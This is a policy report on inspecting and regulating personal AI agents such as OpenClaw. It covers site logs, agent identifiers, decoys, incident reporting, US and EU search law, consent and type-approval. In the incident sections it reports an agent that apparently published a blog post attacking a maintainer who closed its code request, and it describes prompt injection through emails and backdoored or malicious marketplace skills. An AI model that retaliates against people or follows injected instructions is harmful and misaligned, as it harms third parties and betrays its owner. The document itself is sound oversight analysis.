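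Websites can read their own visitor logs without help from an agent's owner. A typical entry gives the visitor's network address, the time, the page and the name the visiting software gives for itself. AI companies publish the names of their crawlers (programs that collect web pages) so that sites can recognise them, but anyone can copy a name. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek*, from August 2026, describes scanners that used the names of 13 AI crawlers while requesting files that often contain passwords. Requests using six of the names came from the same 824 addresses, and the false name for Anthropic's crawler exactly matched the real one.

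A site can detect this fraud by comparing the visitor's address with the list of addresses the AI company publishes. No such list exists for agents that people run at home. An OpenClaw agent on a home computer uses the household's internet connection, and perhaps an ordinary browser and the owner's login, so its visits may look just like the owner's in the site's logs.

### Agent identifiers

An identifier attached to the agent could solve part of this problem. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving one to each instance of an AI system, even a single chat session. The paper compares this to aircraft, where a plane's identifier leads to its own record and to information about all planes of the same model. Someone dealing with an agent could use its identifier to look up any safety certificates, and an investigator could use it after an incident to find out whom to contact.

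Since then, companies and standards bodies have built pieces of such a system, mostly for businesses. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four things an identifier might refer to: the trained model, the agent as configured, the particular running copy, and the authority a person has delegated to it. Of the ten standards, regulations and guidelines the paper assesses, it rates only WIMSE/SPIFFE, which gives short-lived certificates to running programs, as ready for use. A certificate can prove that a trusted program is making a request, but it doesn't cover what the program is allowed to do or what it will do next.

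Authorisation is harder to check when an agent delegates. OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to use your account" screens, works when an owner authorises one agent. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a longer chain, in which the agent passes part of its task to a helper, which may pass it on again. This matters for personal use because Muse already starts helper agents.

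Few agents have their own identity. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared access keys, and the rest let them use credentials made for people. Personal agents often use their owner's credentials by design, because they act through the owner's mailbox and accounts.

An identifier could work like a car's number plate, with a registry that links the number to the owner and discloses the name only after a serious incident. Websites could also use identifiers to decide which agents to admit. But someone who runs open-source software can remove the identifier, and a state that made it compulsory would face legal limits on tracking people. A voluntary scheme would mostly cover the owners least concerned about being identified.

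### Decoy systems

A decoy, or honeypot, is a machine that looks easy to attack and has no real users, so almost anyone who connects to it is suspect. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes how the Shadowserver Foundation, a security non-profit, scanned for 15 tools that use AI agents to find and break into weak systems. It found about 4,200 exposed copies on 23 November 2026. In the preceding two weeks, more than 80 addresses running such tools had also sent traffic to the Foundation's decoys.

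The scan showed which software was at an address, and the decoys recorded the traffic that came from it. Together they are stronger evidence than either alone, but another program at the same address could have sent the traffic, and some of these tools have legitimate uses in security testing.

Decoys of this kind reveal little about ordinary personal agents, because an agent that sorts mail has no reason to connect to them. A web page would reveal more if it contained a hidden instruction that only an agent would follow. But this would mean testing people's agents without asking the owners, and even a harmless instruction might have side effects on an owner's machine.

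Decoys can also show which agents are under threat. CyberDesserts cites GreyNoise data from 31 March, when 9,993 addresses were probing OpenClaw's default port, 3,282 of which GreyNoise classed as malicious. Other software also uses that port, so some of the probes were probably unrelated to OpenClaw.

### Incident reports

Scans can find a weakness before anyone exploits it, while incident reports come only after harm has occurred. Someone must notice the harm, work out that an agent caused it and choose to report it. An owner who finds an empty inbox can do this fairly easily, but a stranger who receives a deceptive message may never learn that an agent wrote it.

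Owners report problems in public. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) used 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw to identify 521 weaknesses. Poor control over access made up 35% of them, unwanted exposure 18% and injection of malicious input 17%. These figures help inspectors decide what to check first, but a reported weakness may not have hurt anyone, and people who post on GitHub are not typical owners.

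Collections of AI incidents rely heavily on press reports and victims' accounts. *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Its summary, labelled as AI-generated, reports confirmed attacks and data breaches in several countries, but the explanation beneath it refers to researchers who demonstrated a compromise. The entry is far from enough evidence for a regulator to conclude that thousands of agents were hijacked.

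Reporting on particular kinds of harm is even more limited. In November 2026, nine months after the MJ Rathbun case, the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment. Without such a collection, the few known cases are weak evidence of how often this harassment happens.

### What unchecked agents have done

Many of the alarming results about OpenClaw come from laboratories. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, describes one study of backdoors hidden in skills. The study reported high success rates, but it used a simulation inspired by OpenClaw, not the real marketplace. Researchers have also studied attacks that could spread from one agent to another. This work shows what is possible and is a good reason to test for these attacks, but it doesn't show that they have harmed any owner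 or stranger.

Malicious skills are the best-documented problem outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues note that anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill to ClawHub. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it examined there, or about 12%. The total for this campaign, known as ClawHavoc, later reached 1,184 as the investigation widened. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a February report by the security company Trend Micro on skills that distributed Atomic macOS Stealer, which steals data from Macs.

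In June, after that campaign, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills, including two that stole information from Macs. These findings show that criminals repeatedly used the marketplace to reach owners. Because they only count skills, they don't show how many people installed one or what those people lost.

The evidence on hijacked installations is weaker. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches, according to Infosecurity Magazine. HEAL Security reports 53,300 from the same team, almost a hundred times as many, although the number of installations had grown far less. Such a link may only mean that the machine or its address was involved in a breach before OpenClaw was installed. A SecurityScorecard executive predicted that somebody would try to turn exposed agents into a botnet (a network of machines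 under an attacker's control). Thousands of agents were clearly open to takeover, but the number that attackers actually took over is unknown.

Some owners are themselves the danger. The DFIR Report describes an attacker's scanning operation whose records include OpenClaw logs, which suggests the attacker used an agent to help run it. Such an owner would be less likely than most to agree to an inspection.

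The clearest case of a personally run agent harming a third party is that of MJ Rathbun. An account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that the project requires a human who understands the changes to be involved in any new code. The account replied, as Willison noted at the time, with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

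Evidence from outside the agent partly explained what had happened. The code request and the blog post were public, and the account's profile had a string of the crustacean emoji that OpenClaw users favour, but none of this identified the person responsible. In mid-February the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. According to The Decoder, the agent was an OpenClaw installation on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator apologised and claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before it appeared. The AI Incident Database lists the deployer in this case as unknown.

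The attack on Shambaugh is therefore well documented, and the operator's account supports the view that an OpenClaw agent carried it out. It is less certain that the agent decided on the attack by itself. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and notes that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Some of the press coverage of the case also included invented quotations. The agent's logs and standing instructions would be much better evidence of who decided what, but they were on a machine that the operator controlled.

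## When an inspector needs the owner's consent

An investigator who wanted to read the logs from the attack on Shambaugh would have needed the operator's permission or a legal power to demand them. The law on such powers developed around homes, hotels, cars and boats, and no court seems to have applied it to a personal AI agent yet. Four questions help predict how a court would apply it: whether looking at the agent counts as a search, whose property or privacy is at stake, what power the inspector relies on, and whether the state can punish someone who refuses. The answers differ between the United States and the European Union.

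### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches by the government. Officials generally conduct a search when they intrude on something a person reasonably expects to keep private. The amendment doesn't restrict private parties, so a bank can ask to see an agent's settings without raising a constitutional question.

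The amount of personal information on a device affects whether an inspector needs the owner's consent. Police may normally search whatever an arrested person is carrying, including a handbag, without a warrant. In Riley v. California (2014), the Supreme Court required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone because phones hold so much personal information. An agent's memory and logs can be at least as revealing as a phone.

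*Riley* was about a device in its owner's pocket. For agents that a company hosts, the most important ruling is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (29 June 2026). After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant ordering Google to hand over location records for phones within 150 metres of the building. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that this was not a search, because under the third-party doctrine people generally lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company, such as bank records. It also argued that two hours of location data reveal little.

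Six of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Kagan's majority opinion compares the location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. Much of a Muse agent's memory is similar material. The Court used the comparison to illustrate its reasoning and did not rule on agents, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that owners give up their privacy by letting Meta store their files.

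The majority didn't accept that Chatrie gave up his rights by switching on the location service. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that Google's prompts did not describe how much data the service collected, and that some warned the phone might not work correctly without the service. A regulator would therefore be unwise to treat an owner's acceptance of Muse's terms of service as permission for a government inspection.

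The majority also refused to exempt small searches. An officer who opens a front door just far enough to see the rug has still searched the house. Forcing an owner to run a program that reports only a version number could therefore be a search, although a court would probably find it reasonable much more readily than a demand for the logs. Reading what a machine shows to anyone on the internet, as Censys does, is probably not a search.

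Before this ruling, *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) applied the Court's earlier test for phone location data to chatbot conversations. The test considers how revealing and comprehensive the data is, and whether it is collected automatically. The case for protection was weakest on automatic collection, because people choose what to type to a chatbot. That case is stronger for an agent that starts on a timer and reads its owner's mail overnight.

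The Court did not decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid. Justice Jackson thought it wasn't, because Google and the police had narrowed the list of users in stages without a judge's supervision. Inspectors might also want to work in stages, checking the agent's version first and opening its logs only if something looks wrong. If they alone decided when to move to the next stage, an owner could raise the same objection.

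### Inspecting a home

Some searches don't require suspicion of a crime. The closest American precedent for a safety inspection at home is the Supreme Court's *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). In November 1963, a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit learned that Camara, who leased the ground floor of an apartment building, was living in part of it. The inspector claimed the building's permit didn't allow this. Camara refused three times to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city charged him with an offence that carried up to six months in jail. The Court held that the city could not prosecute him for refusing.

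Without a warrant, a resident at the door had no way of knowing whether the inspection was necessary, what the inspector was allowed to search or whether the inspector had any authority to be there. A judge could check all of this in advance, though the city argued that requiring warrants would be pointless and that the inspections placed little burden on residents. An owner who receives a message asking for access to an agent is in the same position as that resident, and also has to worry that the message is a fraud.

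The Court made the warrant fairly easy to get. The city needed only reasonable standards for inspecting the area, not evidence that Camara's own rooms were unsafe. These standards can be based on the time since the last inspection, according to TMCEC's *Camara v SF Mun Court* (2023), a summary for Texas municipal courts. Inspectors should normally ask first and seek a warrant only if the resident refuses, so refusing delays such an inspection but doesn't prevent it.

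A legislature could create a similar scheme for agents, letting a judge approve inspections of every installation with a certain critical flaw. No federal statute appears to do so now. The Court accepted the lower standard partly because housing inspections are not personal in nature and don't look for evidence of crime. That reasoning fits a check on version numbers and sandbox settings much better than a search through someone's memory files and sent mail, for which a court might well demand ordinary probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a violation in that particular place.

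Camara didn't own the building, but he could still refuse entry to the part he lived in. Someone who uses a virtual machine in Meta's cloud can similarly argue that they may refuse an inspection of the machine's contents.

### Inspecting a business

Businesses also have Fourth Amendment rights. In *See v. Seattle*, decided the same day as Camara's case, the Supreme Court required a warrant procedure for a fire inspection of a locked warehouse when the owner didn't consent. A regulator that wanted to enter a hosting company's offices would start from this rule.

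There is an exception for closely regulated industries. In New York v. Burger (1987), police without a warrant inspected a Brooklyn junkyard that took cars apart, and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the inspection and set three conditions for others like it:

1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work.
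3. The law must replace the protection of a warrant by telling businesses that inspections will happen and limiting when, where and what officials may inspect.

The third condition is a useful standard for writing inspection laws even where the exception doesn't apply. A law that allowed an annual check of version, network settings and skill list would come much closer to meeting it than one that let officials examine "any AI agent at any time", which would fail.

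The exception for closely regulated industries covers very few businesses. Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) lists liquor sellers, firearms dealers, mines and car junkyards. In the Supreme Court case it discusses, *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the city tried to add hotels. It required them to record each guest's name, address, car and method of payment, and to show the records to any police officer on demand. A hotel operator who refused could get six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court ruled 5–4 that hotels don't pose a comparable danger to the public, and that most of the rules they follow also apply to many other businesses. The same arguments would make it hard to treat AI hosting as a closely regulated industry today, and a private person's agent at home isn't an industry.

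*Patel* gives regulators another option, but the business must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before the state punishes it for refusing. The review happens only if the business objects. An official does not need probable cause to issue an administrative subpoena (a written demand for records), and the recipient can challenge it before facing a penalty. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, reads the decision as applying to most government inspection programmes.

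Delay could be a bigger problem with agents than with hotel registers. The Court noted that police could guard a register until the hearing if they had reason to expect tampering. But an agent may edit its own files as it works, so even an honest owner could lose the evidence. An inspector making a demand would have to ask the owner to preserve a copy immediately, and the question of access would be settled later.

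### Random checks and lost benefits

Inspectors often can't check everyone, so they have to choose whom to check. In Delaware v. Prouse (1979), a patrolman stopped a car to check the driver's licence and registration without suspecting anything. The Supreme Court held that officers could not make such stops at their own discretion. It did not rule out methods that treat drivers alike, such as stopping all traffic at a roadblock.

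A regulator that inspected agents because an official disliked their owners would have the problem the Court identified in Prouse. Selecting agents by a published lottery would avoid that problem, but the regulator would still need legal authority to inspect the agents selected. Drivers on a public road also have less privacy than people at home, so a check that is lawful at a roadblock isn't automatically lawful on a home computer.

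The state can sometimes withhold a benefit from someone who refuses an inspection, without making the refusal a crime. Barbara James, a mother in New York, received welfare payments for her child. When she refused to let a caseworker visit her home, the city moved to end the payments. In Wyman v. James (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against her. The majority doubted that the visit was a search in the usual sense, because James could refuse it without being prosecuted. It also considered the visit reasonable even if it was a search, partly because caseworkers gave written notice and didn't force their way in.

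Wyman is the best American precedent for making a benefit conditional on an inspection. It also shows that an inspection can be lawful even when refusing it has serious consequences for the person who refuses. But the case concerned public money and a scheduled conversation at home. Copying an agent's files would be more intrusive, and after Riley a court would probably treat it as a search.

### Three rulings on compulsory tracking

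An agent could continually report on itself instead of waiting for an inspector. Three federal appeals courts have ruled on requirements that vehicles do this.

| Rule | What the device records or sends | Who must use it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic logs for truckers | Driving hours, with the truck's location at intervals | Commercial drivers who must record their hours | The Seventh Circuit upheld it in 2016 |
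| Remote ID for drones | An identifier and the positions of the drone and its controls, by radio during flight | Most drone pilots, including many hobbyists | The D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2022 |
| GPS for charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico | The boat's position every hour, whatever its use | Owners of federally permitted charter boats | The Fifth Circuit struck it down in 2023 |

In the truckers' case, Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Department of Transportation, independent drivers argued that the device was an unlawful search. The court assumed for the sake of argument that it could be a search, but found it reasonable under the exception for closely regulated industries. The federal government had limited truckers' hours since the 1930s, drivers already had to keep logs, and Congress had ordered the change to electronic logs because paper ones were easy to falsify.

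Hobby drones have no such history. In RaceDayQuads v. Federal Aviation Administration, the D.C. Circuit held instead that pilots generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the location of a drone in flight, because drones usually fly where other people can see them. The broadcast contains an identifier but not the pilot's name, and it ends when the flight does. The court judged the rule as a whole, so a pilot can still argue that a particular use of the data goes too far.

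The charter-boat tracking rule applied even when an owner took the boat out with family. In Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. Department of Commerce, the Fifth Circuit held that the fisheries statute didn't authorise the rule and that the agency had not properly considered privacy or weighed the costs. Because the court decided the case on those grounds, it did not hold that every tracker of this kind would be an unconstitutional search, though it questioned whether charter fishing was a closely regulated industry.

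Courts upheld the tracking rules that had a clear basis in law and covered either a long-regulated trade or something done in public view. A rule requiring home agents to send the government a full activity log would most resemble the charter-boat rule. It would record private and professional use together, at all hours, and no established system of agent regulation would support it. The log would also reveal much more than a boat's position does.

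A rule that only required an agent to present an identifier when it contacts strangers would be closer to Remote ID, because the website or person contacted sees that contact anyway. But a government that collected all the identifiers in one database could reconstruct what each owner's agent does online, and *Chatrie* suggests that courts would take this seriously. None of the three appeals courts could consider that ruling.

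### The AI Act and private owners

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and releases it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, but the definition excludes people who use one in a personal, non-professional activity. Someone whose agent sorts the family's mail therefore has none of a deployer's duties, such as keeping logs for a regulator or cooperating with an inspection. The exclusion depends on what the agent is used for, so a freelance designer whose agent also invoices clients is a deployer for the invoicing.

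Even deployers have few duties in most cases. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. General-purpose agents aren't automatically classed as high-risk.

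The timetable leaves another gap. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and the duties of companies that make general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over those companies on 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to apply from the same day, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as Gardhouse and colleagues note.

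Authorities can demand much more from providers than from private owners. For a general-purpose model, the Commission can request documents, evaluate the model itself and seek access to source code. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply. For high-risk systems, national authorities will be able to examine technical documents and training data, and the source code if other methods of checking have failed. General EU law on product checks also lets them buy samples under a false identity, take them apart and enter premises that a company uses for business. It gives them no comparable power to enter a private owner's home. An inspector can thus test a fresh copy of OpenClaw or question OpenAI about a Dot without involving any owner. (EU rules on approving products before sale add further checks on providers.)

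Owners of open-source agents often change them, and some changes could turn an owner into a provider:

- **Releasing a version.** An owner who supplies a modified agent to others under a new name, as part of a commercial activity, is a provider even if the agent is free. Posting a hobby project online is less likely to count.
- **Changing the purpose.** Suppose the freelance designer sets up a general agent to rank job applicants. Recruitment is one of the listed high-risk areas, so the designer takes on a provider's duties for that system once they apply.
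- **Substantially modifying a high-risk system.** This covers changes that the original safety assessment didn't foresee and that affect whether the system meets the rules.
- **Retraining the model.** Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Almost no private owner could afford this.

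Installing a skill, editing the memory or switching models for private use will usually not make anyone a provider. The answer is less clear when the agent makes the change itself. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes systems stay fairly stable after release and that identifiable people are responsible for each part. An OpenClaw agent that writes itself a skill for ranking applicants fits neither assumption, and the owner might not know that the agent's purpose had changed.

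Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU country and many others, protects private life, the home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere only if the law provides for it, the aim is legitimate and the measure is necessary in a democratic society. In practice, courts ask whether the measure is proportionate and has safeguards against abuse.

Camenzind v. Switzerland (1997) is a close precedent for compulsory inspection. A telecommunications official searched a man's home for a cordless phone that lacked Swiss approval. No judge had authorised the search, but the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Article 8. The law limited such searches, only one official carried out this one, and Camenzind could read the file and call a lawyer before it began. The official checked the phones and televisions without looking through furniture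 or documents. European human rights law may therefore allow a narrow compulsory check of whether a home device meets technical rules. Inspecting an agent's memory would go further, because it would be like reading the documents that the official left alone.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states have considered limits on technology regulation that go beyond the Constitution. Montana was the first to enact one, in April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies when the government restricts private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" in a way that infringes rights to property and free expression. The restriction must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Lawyers call this kind of test strict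 scrutiny, and few restrictions pass it.

The definition of computational resources includes hardware, software and algorithms, so it almost certainly covers a home agent. Government actions include any "condition, test, permit, or administrative practice" that restricts the common or intended use of such resources. A Montana rule that banned people from running an agent until it passed an inspection would clearly qualify. An inspection that owners could refuse without losing anything probably wouldn't, because it would not restrict their use of the agent.

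Montana could still try to justify a compulsory scheme, because the Act lists addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public as a compelling interest. To rely on that interest, the state would have to show that milder measures, such as prosecuting fraud after it happens, would not achieve its aim. The Act binds only state and local government, so Congress could create an inspection scheme that applied in Montana.

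Supporters want the government to have to justify a new restriction before it takes effect. *Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire* argues for a similar bill with this requirement on behalf of the American Legislative Exchange Council, which promotes a model version. Opponents worry that regulators would have to wait for proven harm. With agents, much of the evidence of harm is in files that only the owner can open.

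Montana appears to be the only state with such a law so far. New Hampshire's bill went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026). Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that South Dakota was considering a bill and that one in Idaho stalled in committee. An Ohio House committee has approved *House Bill 392*, but the full House had not passed it as of August. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's analysis, the bill as introduced would also cover existing rules, because it would stop agencies from maintaining or enforcing restrictions that fail the test.

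### What makes consent valid

An inspector who has no power to compel an inspection needs the owner's consent, and a click on "I agree" may not be enough. Consent is valid if it is informed, specific and revocable, and if the owner does not have to give it to get something essential.

EU data protection law comes close to this standard. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and as easy to withdraw as to give. It also states that people often can't freely refuse a public authority, so a European regulator should base its handling of the data on a power or task set out in law, even if it also lets owners refuse the inspection.

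American law on searches is less demanding. Under Schneckloth v. Bustamonte (1973), courts consider all the circumstances to decide whether consent was voluntary, but police don't have to tell people that they may refuse. Under Bumper v. North Carolina (1968), consent is invalid if officers obtain it by claiming they have the power to search anyway. An inspection scheme can be stricter than this legal minimum, and would need to be to give owners a real choice.

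**Informed** consent means the owner knows which files the inspector will open, who will see the results and what happens if the inspector finds something illegal. Most owners don't know what their agent has stored, so the scheme should show them a list first. The owner must also answer the request personally. An agent with access to the owner's mailbox could accept an inspection request by itself or by following instructions in a malicious email, so the scheme should confirm consent through a channel the agent doesn't control.

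**Specific** consent covers one purpose and a defined set of material. The owner who let an inspector check OpenClaw's version, skills and settings, but not its memory files, gave specific consent. If the inspector then finds a suspicious skill, that consent still doesn't cover reading the memory files.

Consent is **revocable** if the owner can stop the inspection at any point. Withdrawal is harder to apply to data the inspector has already taken. Some American courts have let investigators keep searching a copy of a hard drive that they made before the owner withdrew consent. An inspector can avoid this problem by running the checks on the owner's machine and taking only the results. A certificate based on those results can reasonably expire when the owner withdraws consent, but a warning about a dangerous flaw shouldn't have to.

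Consent is not a condition for getting something essential if the owner can refuse and still use a bank account, see a doctor or receive public services. A discount or a badge is not essential in this sense. Wyman shows that American courts may accept much stronger pressure than the loss of these, so a scheme could be lawful even if the owner's agreement is not free in any ordinary sense. How far services may go in demanding proof of a check is a question about conditional access.

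### Other people in the agent's memory

An owner's agent may store a friend's diagnosis, a sister's address and a colleague's complaints about their employer. The owner can't waive these people's privacy the way a person waives their own.

American constitutional law mostly doesn't require consent from other people whose information an agent holds. Someone who sends a letter usually loses Fourth Amendment protection for the recipient's copy, and the recipient may show it to officials. Under United States v. Matlock (1974), police may also search a shared place with the consent of someone who has joint access to it or control over it. But under Georgia v. Randolph (2006), police can't rely on one resident's consent if another resident is at the door and objects. A couple who share an agent might face a similar conflict, though no court has said whether the objecting partner would have to be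 present in some sense.

Live monitoring is more restricted than reading stored files. De Mello Barreto notes that federal communications law lets companies access messages with consent, among other exceptions. Federal law generally requires only one participant's consent to an interception, but about a dozen states require everyone's for at least some communications. In those states, an inspector who watched an agent's conversations live could break the law even if the owner consented.

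In Europe, the GDPR doesn't apply to what people do with data in a purely personal or household activity, so an owner normally needs no permission to keep notes about friends. An inspector can't use that exemption and needs a separate legal basis for handling the friends' data, such as a task set out in law. The inspector must collect no more than the purpose requires and, in most cases, must also inform the friends, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort. The rules for health information are stricter.

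An owner can give an inspector access to the machine, but this doesn't settle what the inspector may do with information about other people. The practical answer is to see as little of it as possible by using automated checks wherever they are enough. If an incident requires reading messages, the inspector can limit the search to certain dates and people and remove everyone else's names.

### Applying the law to the three hosting arrangements

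When a private owner is not suspected of a crime, whether an inspector needs the owner's consent depends more on the type of material than on who stores it.

| Material | Company hosts everything | Own machine, remote model | Everything on the owner's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and standard software | Provider can supply it without the owner | Model company or software project can supply copies; only the owner can show what is installed | Public copies are available; only the owner can show what is installed |
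| Personal settings and added skills | Owner's consent, or a legal demand to the provider | Owner's consent, or a warrant for the machine | Owner's consent, or a warrant for the machine |
| Memory and logs | Owner's consent, or probably a warrant served on the provider | The same for the machine; probably a warrant for the model company's records of prompts | Owner's consent, or a warrant for the machine |
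| Duty of a private owner under the AI Act to admit an inspector | None | None | None |

With Muse or Dots, a regulator can examine the shared software and the model through the company, without asking any owner. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office can also supervise a system whose maker built the underlying model, as OpenAI did for Dots. But after *Chatrie*, an American regulator should expect to need a warrant or the owner's consent to see the contents of an individual machine.

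Governments can also require companies to report problems. de Mello Barreto points to an American law under which companies must report child sexual abuse material that they find but don't have to look for it. Appeals courts have upheld the law because companies decide for themselves whether to search. A duty to report serious agent incidents could work the same way, but it would give companies a reason not to look for them. If a law instead ordered Meta to read every owner's logs, courts might treat Meta as acting for the government, and the Fourth Amendment would apply.

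Companies can also give up their own access to records. In July 2025, Google moved its users' location histories onto their devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer warrants like the one in Chatrie's case. If Meta delivers its promised virtual machine with a key that only the owner holds, Meta could not comply with a demand for readable memory files. A government could try to forbid such designs, but in Europe it would have to overcome Podchasov v. Russia (2024), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that a duty to decrypt messages was disproportionate because it would weaken encryption for all users.

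When an OpenClaw agent uses a rented model, an inspector could ask the model company for the prompts it has kept instead of entering the owner's home. But an American inspector would probably need a warrant either way, because those prompts are more like the private material in *Chatrie* than like bank records.

If everything runs on the owner's machine, no company can provide the records. An American inspector needs the owner's consent or a warrant. Even with a warrant, the inspector may be unable to read an encrypted disk, because American courts disagree about when they can force someone to reveal a passcode. In Europe, a private owner can turn a product-safety inspector away without breaking the AI Act.

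People harmed by an agent can sue, which requires neither the owner's consent nor an inspection power. A court can then order the owner to hand over relevant logs and penalise a refusal. But Shambaugh would first have had to find out whom to sue, and the logs would have had to survive until then.

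## Certifying an agent before it reaches its owner

Regulators can avoid most of the consent problem by certifying a type of agent before anyone owns a copy. The maker hands over a sample and opens its records because it can't sell the product otherwise, so nobody has to enter a home or read an owner's mail.

### How certification works

A new car model in Europe goes through roughly these steps:

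1. Authorities set requirements that a laboratory can measure. "Good brakes" becomes a rule that the car must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres.
2. A laboratory tests one or a few cars that the maker supplies.
3. Auditors visit the maker to see whether its factory can keep producing cars that match the sample.
4. An authority approves the type, and the maker certifies that each car it builds conforms to it.
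5. Authorities watch the market by collecting complaints and testing cars already on sale.
6. If a model turns out to be dangerous, an authority can order the maker to repair or withdraw it.

One requirement for a personal agent might be that it never pays more than the owner's limit without approval, even when an email tells it to. The laboratory would test a fresh copy with an invented mailbox and a fake payment service. Auditors would examine how the provider tests its updates and responds to reports of flaws, and the certificate would name the model, the harness and the standard skills. The provider of a hosted agent could recall it very quickly by replacing the software on every machine overnight, but this wouldn't remove what the agent had already written to its memory.

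Consent matters again only at the fifth step, if authorities want to inspect agents that people are already using. Even then, the authorities can start by opening their own accounts.

### Self-declaration or an independent test

Under self-declaration, the maker tests its own product and signs a statement that it meets the requirements. For most consumer electronics sold in the EU, the CE mark means only that the maker has done this. American car makers also certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and the government buys some of them to check. European authorities instead approve each car model before it goes on sale.

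Singapore's cybersecurity label for home devices combines both methods. For the first two of its four levels, the maker declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as having no shared default password, and that its developers followed secure practices. For the third, an approved laboratory analyses the software, and for the fourth, testers also try to break into the device.

Self-declaration is cheap and fast, which matters for software that changes every week. But it is much less convincing for claims about behaviour, because the provider chooses the test. Zhang and colleagues' two testing tools produced very different failure rates for the same agent, and a provider could honestly declare the lower rate.

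An independent body can also miss a fault if the maker controls what it sees. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, audited the quality system of the French firm PIP, which secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone and hid the evidence before the auditors' announced visits. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's highest court later held that such a body has no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices unless it has evidence that something is wrong. An agent laboratory that tests only the copy a provider prepares for it could be deceived in the same way.

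### Approving software that keeps changing

Certification suits a product that stays the same after approval. Regulators of vehicles, medical devices and connected products have each had to decide which software changes need a new assessment.

| Rules | Change that needs a fresh assessment | Change that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156, for vehicles | One that affects something an existing approval covers, such as steering | One that leaves the approved systems alone, such as a new music app |
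| US change plans, for medical devices | One outside the agreed plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | One that the plan describes and that passes the plan's tests |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, for connected products | One that affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the intended purpose | A security fix that lowers risk and keeps the purpose |

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) came into force on 22 January 2021. itemis' *UNECE R156* describes two separate assessments that a vehicle maker must pass. Auditors first examine the maker's system for managing updates, and its certificate lasts at most three years. An authority then assesses the vehicle type.

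The rules link each approval to the software behind it with a Regulation X Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN, where X stands for the UN regulation. Steering and braking, for example, have separate numbers. According to the testing company UL, the maker defines each number, which represents the software relevant to that approval. If an update to the steering software requires an extended or new approval, the maker must change the steering number. An inspector can read the numbers through the car's diagnostic port and compare the software with a register the maker must keep. Updating a car already registered to an owner also requires a number for every approval assessed during the update, unless the maker plans no software updates for that system, according to a UN task force paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*.

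An agent could have separate, similar numbers for spending controls, mail access and password storage. If the provider rewrote the code that enforces a spending limit, it would have to seek new approval and change the number for spending controls. Adding a skill for finding recipes would not change any of the numbers.

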